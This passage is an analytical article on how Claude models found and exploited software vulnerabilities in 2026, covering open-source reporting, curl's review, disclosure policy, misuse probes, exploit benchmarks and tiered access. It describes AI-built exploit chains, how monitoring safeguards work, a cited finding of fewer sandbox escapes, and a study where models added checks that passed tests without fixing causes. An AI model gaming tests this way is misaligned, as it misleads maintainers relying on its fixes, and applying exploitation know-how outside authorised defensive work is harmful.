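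Garrity has better evidence on two other points. He found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, as one would expect when findings wait a long time for review. He also found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, outside reviewers had mostly agreed with the later model's ratings. The maintainers are more likely to be right about severity, and they may differ from the reviewers because they know better how people use their software. The comparison also leaves out findings that the maintainers never rated.

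VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Garrity's September article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, and his argument that AI companies' totals are a poor guide to danger suits that business. But his list of CVEs is public, and readers can check the ledger figures. Anthropic sells the model and has at least as strong an interest in how people read the dashboard. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article came out.

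### OSS Scanner and the maintainers' response

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and emails its findings to the maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Maintainers have to apply, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports or leave.

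Before the launch, penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 findings from an early version that were rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and one invalid, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The article also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

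Other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October, and on 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Claude had rated one as medium and 44 as low. When Garrity wrote his article four days later, curl had published 34 of the reports. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing nine. Garrity thought this cast doubt on the true positive rate, but that rate covers findings that outside firms have checked, and nobody had checked these.

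The team's verdict on all 45 came on 18 November, in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, Claude's proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Even so, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, making them much better than the junk reports that ended the bounty. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. About 80% were "just a bug", against an average of 43% for vulnerability reports earlier in the year. He added that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

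Stenberg also found the reports too long. The proposed patches were sometimes almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. When he wrote, 11 bugs were still open. Many of the bugs were problems no user had ever run into. He said that curl had joined willingly and that bug reports help improve it, but that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

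### Shorter deadlines from 2027

Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner have no mandatory 90-day deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates the finding and tells the maintainers. Anthropic will shorten the wait before it shares details of flaws reported under its ordinary policy from 1 January 2027. It aims to share them after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, or when a patch is released, if sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

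The same policy gives maintainers some protection. Anthropic says it will generally defer to them when they disagree with its severity rating, which could move a flaw from the 30-day limit to the 45-day one. It will also try to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many findings, and will normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but it will still publish when the deadline passes.

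The Ghostscript maintainers answered on the day they received the report and had a candidate patch for every flaw, but they took 46 days to release their fix. Under the new rules, their 30-day limit would have ended on 19 May even with the full extension, two days before the release.

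## The argument over a capability that serves attackers too

A model that helps maintainers find flaws can also help attackers find them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this "dual-use" risk in the February announcement. Anthropic still made Opus 4.6 generally available the same day.

### The case for release

Carlini and colleagues argued that defenders should move quickly and "secure as much code as possible while the window exists". The argument depends on who finds a flaw first. If a maintainer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, an attacker who later runs the same search on the updated code won't find that flaw.

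A general release doesn't guarantee that order, because attackers get the model on the same day as everyone else. Anthropic had a head start, since it had found the CGIF overflow in December 2025. But by 5 February, maintainers had fixed only some of the 500 vulnerabilities. In principle, a customer could have used Opus 4.6 to find some of the others before they were fixed.

Anthropic responded by introducing probes for cyber misuse alongside Opus 4.6. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes that represent what it is working on, and estimates whether the model is doing a particular kind of harmful work. Anthropic said it might also block malicious traffic in real time. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", and said they wanted to work with security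 researchers to reduce that friction.

Some friction for legitimate users is hard to avoid, because a request to find an overflow in a library looks the same whether it comes from the maintainer or an attacker. A probe may detect that Claude is writing an exploit, but not whether the user has permission to attack the target. Blocking strict enough to stop attackers therefore also stops professional testers. The announcement gave no figures for how often the probes caught misuse or flagged legitimate work.

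### The system card's cyber tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability levels at which the company must strengthen its protections, but it had no such level for cyberattacks, so no score on a cyber test could have required Anthropic to restrict Opus 4.6.

The system card reports results on hacking exercises in which the model must break into a program or system and retrieve hidden text. Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each exercise.

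| Type of exercise | Solved |
|---|---|
| Web applications | 13 of 13 |
| Analysing compiled programs | 6 of 6 |
| Networks of several machines | 5 of 5 |
| Cryptography | 16 of 18 |
| Taking over insecure software on a server | 5 of 7 |

Opus 4.6 scored lowest in the category closest to writing exploits for memory corruption. In the CyberGym test, it reproduced 66% of known vulnerabilities with one attempt at each. Anthropic wrote that the model failed many of the hardest tasks but showed signs of abilities the company had not expected until later.

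The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model for a week before release. It found new vulnerabilities in both open- and closed-source software and committed to reporting them. These findings are useful outside support for the claim that Opus 4.6 helps people find unknown flaws. But in some sessions the model assisted human experts, and the model's system card does not list separately what the model found alone.

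### OpenAI's choice on the same day

Also on 5 February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its internal framework. Paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming. OpenAI delayed full access through the API, which lets other software send requests to the model automatically, and restricted uses that could automate attacks at scale. Security professionals could apply for fuller access through a vetting process. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was taking these steps as a precaution.

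Nolan called OpenAI's approach the more cautious one, which is fair about access. But the "high" rating is a poor guide to which model was more dangerous, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber level that Opus 4.6 could have reached. More importantly, OpenAI checked who some of its users were before allowing them riskier uses, while Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring what its users did. Anthropic later adopted vetting too.

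### Bressers's objection

Josh Bressers, of the podcast Open Source Security, wrote in *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* that preventing misuse was "probably impossible". Even if Anthropic found a way to admit only well-meaning users, attackers could go to another provider or download an open model and run it where no company can monitor it. Bressers had tried a new open model from the Qwen family and thought it was "not bad". He added that an automated tool doesn't have to be very good to beat people at reviewing code for vulnerabilities, because people find it so difficult.

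The best reply is that restrictions can give defenders time even if they eventually fail. If the strongest models are well ahead of the alternatives, defenders can use the lead to fix flaws that weaker models would miss. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. That forecast supports much of Bressers's point, because it implies that the lead is temporary.

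The lead may have been small. According to the research group Epoch AI, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, although the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at developing exploits. A lead also helps only if people use the time to install fixes, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November.

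Monitoring has some value even when attackers have other options. Anthropic's system card mentions two campaigns the company detected and disrupted, one by criminals extorting money and one it attributed to a state-sponsored espionage group. Both groups used a model that Anthropic could monitor. The cases also support Bressers's argument, since the safeguards at the time did not keep either group from starting.

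### Firefox and the gap between finding and exploiting

In March, Anthropic had evidence that defenders were ahead. Ben Asher and colleagues had Opus 4.6 search for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. It reported a use-after-free within 20 minutes, and by the time the researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, it had produced 50 more inputs that caused crashes. Over two weeks, the work covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and yielded 14 high-severity flaws, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025.

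The researchers then gave Claude the flaws and asked for exploits. To succeed, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker might. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced a working exploit in two cases. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's usual protections, most importantly the sandbox. The sandbox confines code from a web page so that a flaw in one part of the browser does not expose the whole computer.

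Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Claude was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. That advantage is much smaller against skilled attackers than against people who can't write exploits, because a skilled attacker can write an exploit by hand for a flaw Claude has found. The researchers also thought the gap between Claude's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them was unlikely to last very long.

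### Mythos Preview

It lasted about a month. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser with no human help after the first prompt. Anthropic did not release it generally but gave access through Project Glasswing to a limited group, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* described as critical industry partners and open-source developers. Cheng and colleagues later wrote that the model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction. They were most worried that it could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

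Their May post compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a test that academic researchers had built from 898 patched vulnerabilities. Each model received the flawed code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to gain control of the program. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The results measure only exploitation, since the models did not have to find the flaws. The testers had also switched off some security protections.

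ExploitBench, another academic test, used 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and kept an important protection, V8's internal sandbox, on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the standard test software, although one succeeded on two flaws with a proprietary setup. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

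### Attacks on flaws that already have a fix

A fix protects only the people who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maintainer repaired, then attack anyone who has not updated. Security researchers call such flaws N-days. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues measured how much Claude could speed this up (*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). They tested Anthropic's public models with the safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same results.

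The Firefox test used 18 patches to the JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two and Opus 4.6 built one. The models attacked the engine as a separate program, so the exploits did not have to get past the browser's main sandbox. Mozilla updates quickly, but the median wait for these patches between a fix appearing in its public code and the release reaching users was 19 days. Fifteen of the 18 patches shipped in Firefox 148, the same release that fixed most of the bugs Claude had reported to Mozilla.

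The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Xiao and colleagues gave the models compiled versions of the software from before and after 21 patches, along with Microsoft's public notices. Mythos Preview turned eight of the flaws into exploits that raised a user with few privileges to full control of the machine. These cost a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.6's two crude Firefox exploits had cost about the same each three months earlier, but were much less serious.

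None of the public models tested produced a full Windows exploit. The attacks also assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the computer. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that a real campaign would still involve choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

### Five complete attacks in October

On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks built by an unreleased research model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) explained what each attack required and whether a fix existed.

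| Target | Result | Condition | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs the attacker's code outside the sandbox | Victim opens a web page | 20 October |
| Safari | Exposes data from other sites where the victim has logged in | Victim opens a web page | 29 June |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone | Attacker has the phone and a USB connection | No public record; Anthropic says Google fixed it |
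| Windows server | Crashes the server repeatedly | Server accepts HTTP/3, a web protocol | April |
| Linux server | Gives the attacker full control without a login | Server accepts multipath TCP, a networking feature | 15 October |

The Chrome result most clearly shows the change since March. Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a browser without its sandbox. Less than eight months later, a Claude model escaped the sandbox in an ordinary copy of Chrome.

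Anthropic built all five in a laboratory and reported the flaws before publishing. Outsiders can check most of the fixes, but not how much of the work the model did. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for some of the fixes. Anthropic says the model needed "little human involvement", but The Hacker News noted that the company does not explain what people did at each step. The public record for the Windows flaw doesn't list who found it.

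One study gives reason to doubt that models help defenders as much with repairing flaws as with finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 to patch six serious and complicated flaws, using the access that each company gives to vetted security users. Both models rarely produced a complete fix without changing the program's other behaviour. Often they closed one route to the flaw and missed others, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six cases were deliberately difficult, so a general failure rate can't be drawn from them, and the researchers work for a security vendor, 1Password.

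### Attacks in the wild

So far, attackers are not using a larger share of known flaws, although one might expect them to if AI had made attacks much easier. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public catalogue in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

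Attacks can increase even if the share of vulnerabilities that attackers use stays the same. At 1.4%, attackers would use about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. The share could even fall while attacks increased, if AI added minor flaws to the catalogue faster than attackers added targets.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) supports the idea that exploitation is rising. According to *Google*, Greig's (2026) article about the report in The Record, 141 vulnerabilities were exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's share implies, so the two evidently count exploitation differently. It is safer to compare each source's figures with its own earlier ones.

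Google's researchers attributed the rise to the fast exploitation of particular high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days, and said attackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. This fits the June tests. But Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee said only that it was "possible" that attackers found studying patches with AI easier than using it to discover zero-days, and the fact that the rise came during 2026 doesn't show that AI caused it.

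The figures for flaws found by AI are similarly low. VulnCheck counted 1,061 of them in the first half of the year and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI is for now helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. But a flaw is counted only if someone credits an AI system with finding it, and those who do are mostly defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to disclose it. The 1.3% therefore measures how often attackers exploit flaws that defenders report, and is weak evidence of how attackers use AI.

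A higher share would not prove that AI was to blame, either. The security executive Aviv Nahum told Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from. The growing amount of exploit code online is also weak evidence. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 public exploits and analyses by mid-August, 87% of the total for 2025. But VulnCheck's most common reason for rejecting a GitHub project was that it contained no exploit code.

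The time between disclosure and the first attack would be a better indicator, because the June tests suggest AI can shorten it. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That leaves little time for a company that installs updates monthly, whether or not the attackers used AI. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends deciding what to fix first based on evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can reach the system and the harm to the business, because a severity score alone is not enough.

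### Who could use what by late 2026

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. The new programme has three levels. Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks, to test where each level's limits lie, and Todd reported the results.

| Access | Who can apply | Permitted work | Attack trials blocked |
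|---|---|---|---|
| General | No application needed | Ordinary use | All, at the first prompt |
| Defense | Infrastructure operators, smaller security firms, maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also attacking systems with the owner's permission | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software | The fewest restrictions | Not reported |

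With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the 50 trials, the same number as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but for most attack work it relies on having approved the right organisations. Those organisations must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized access.

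Anthropic has also tried limiting the ability itself. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July model, thezvi writes that the model was weaker at cyberattacks than Anthropic's strongest models, partly because the company had avoided relevant training. This protects against users who get around the safeguards, but it leaves defenders with a weaker tool.

At the top of its range, Anthropic instead sells one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview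 from the public in April, but by November it was selling the public a model from the same line and relying on safeguards to withhold the dangerous abilities.
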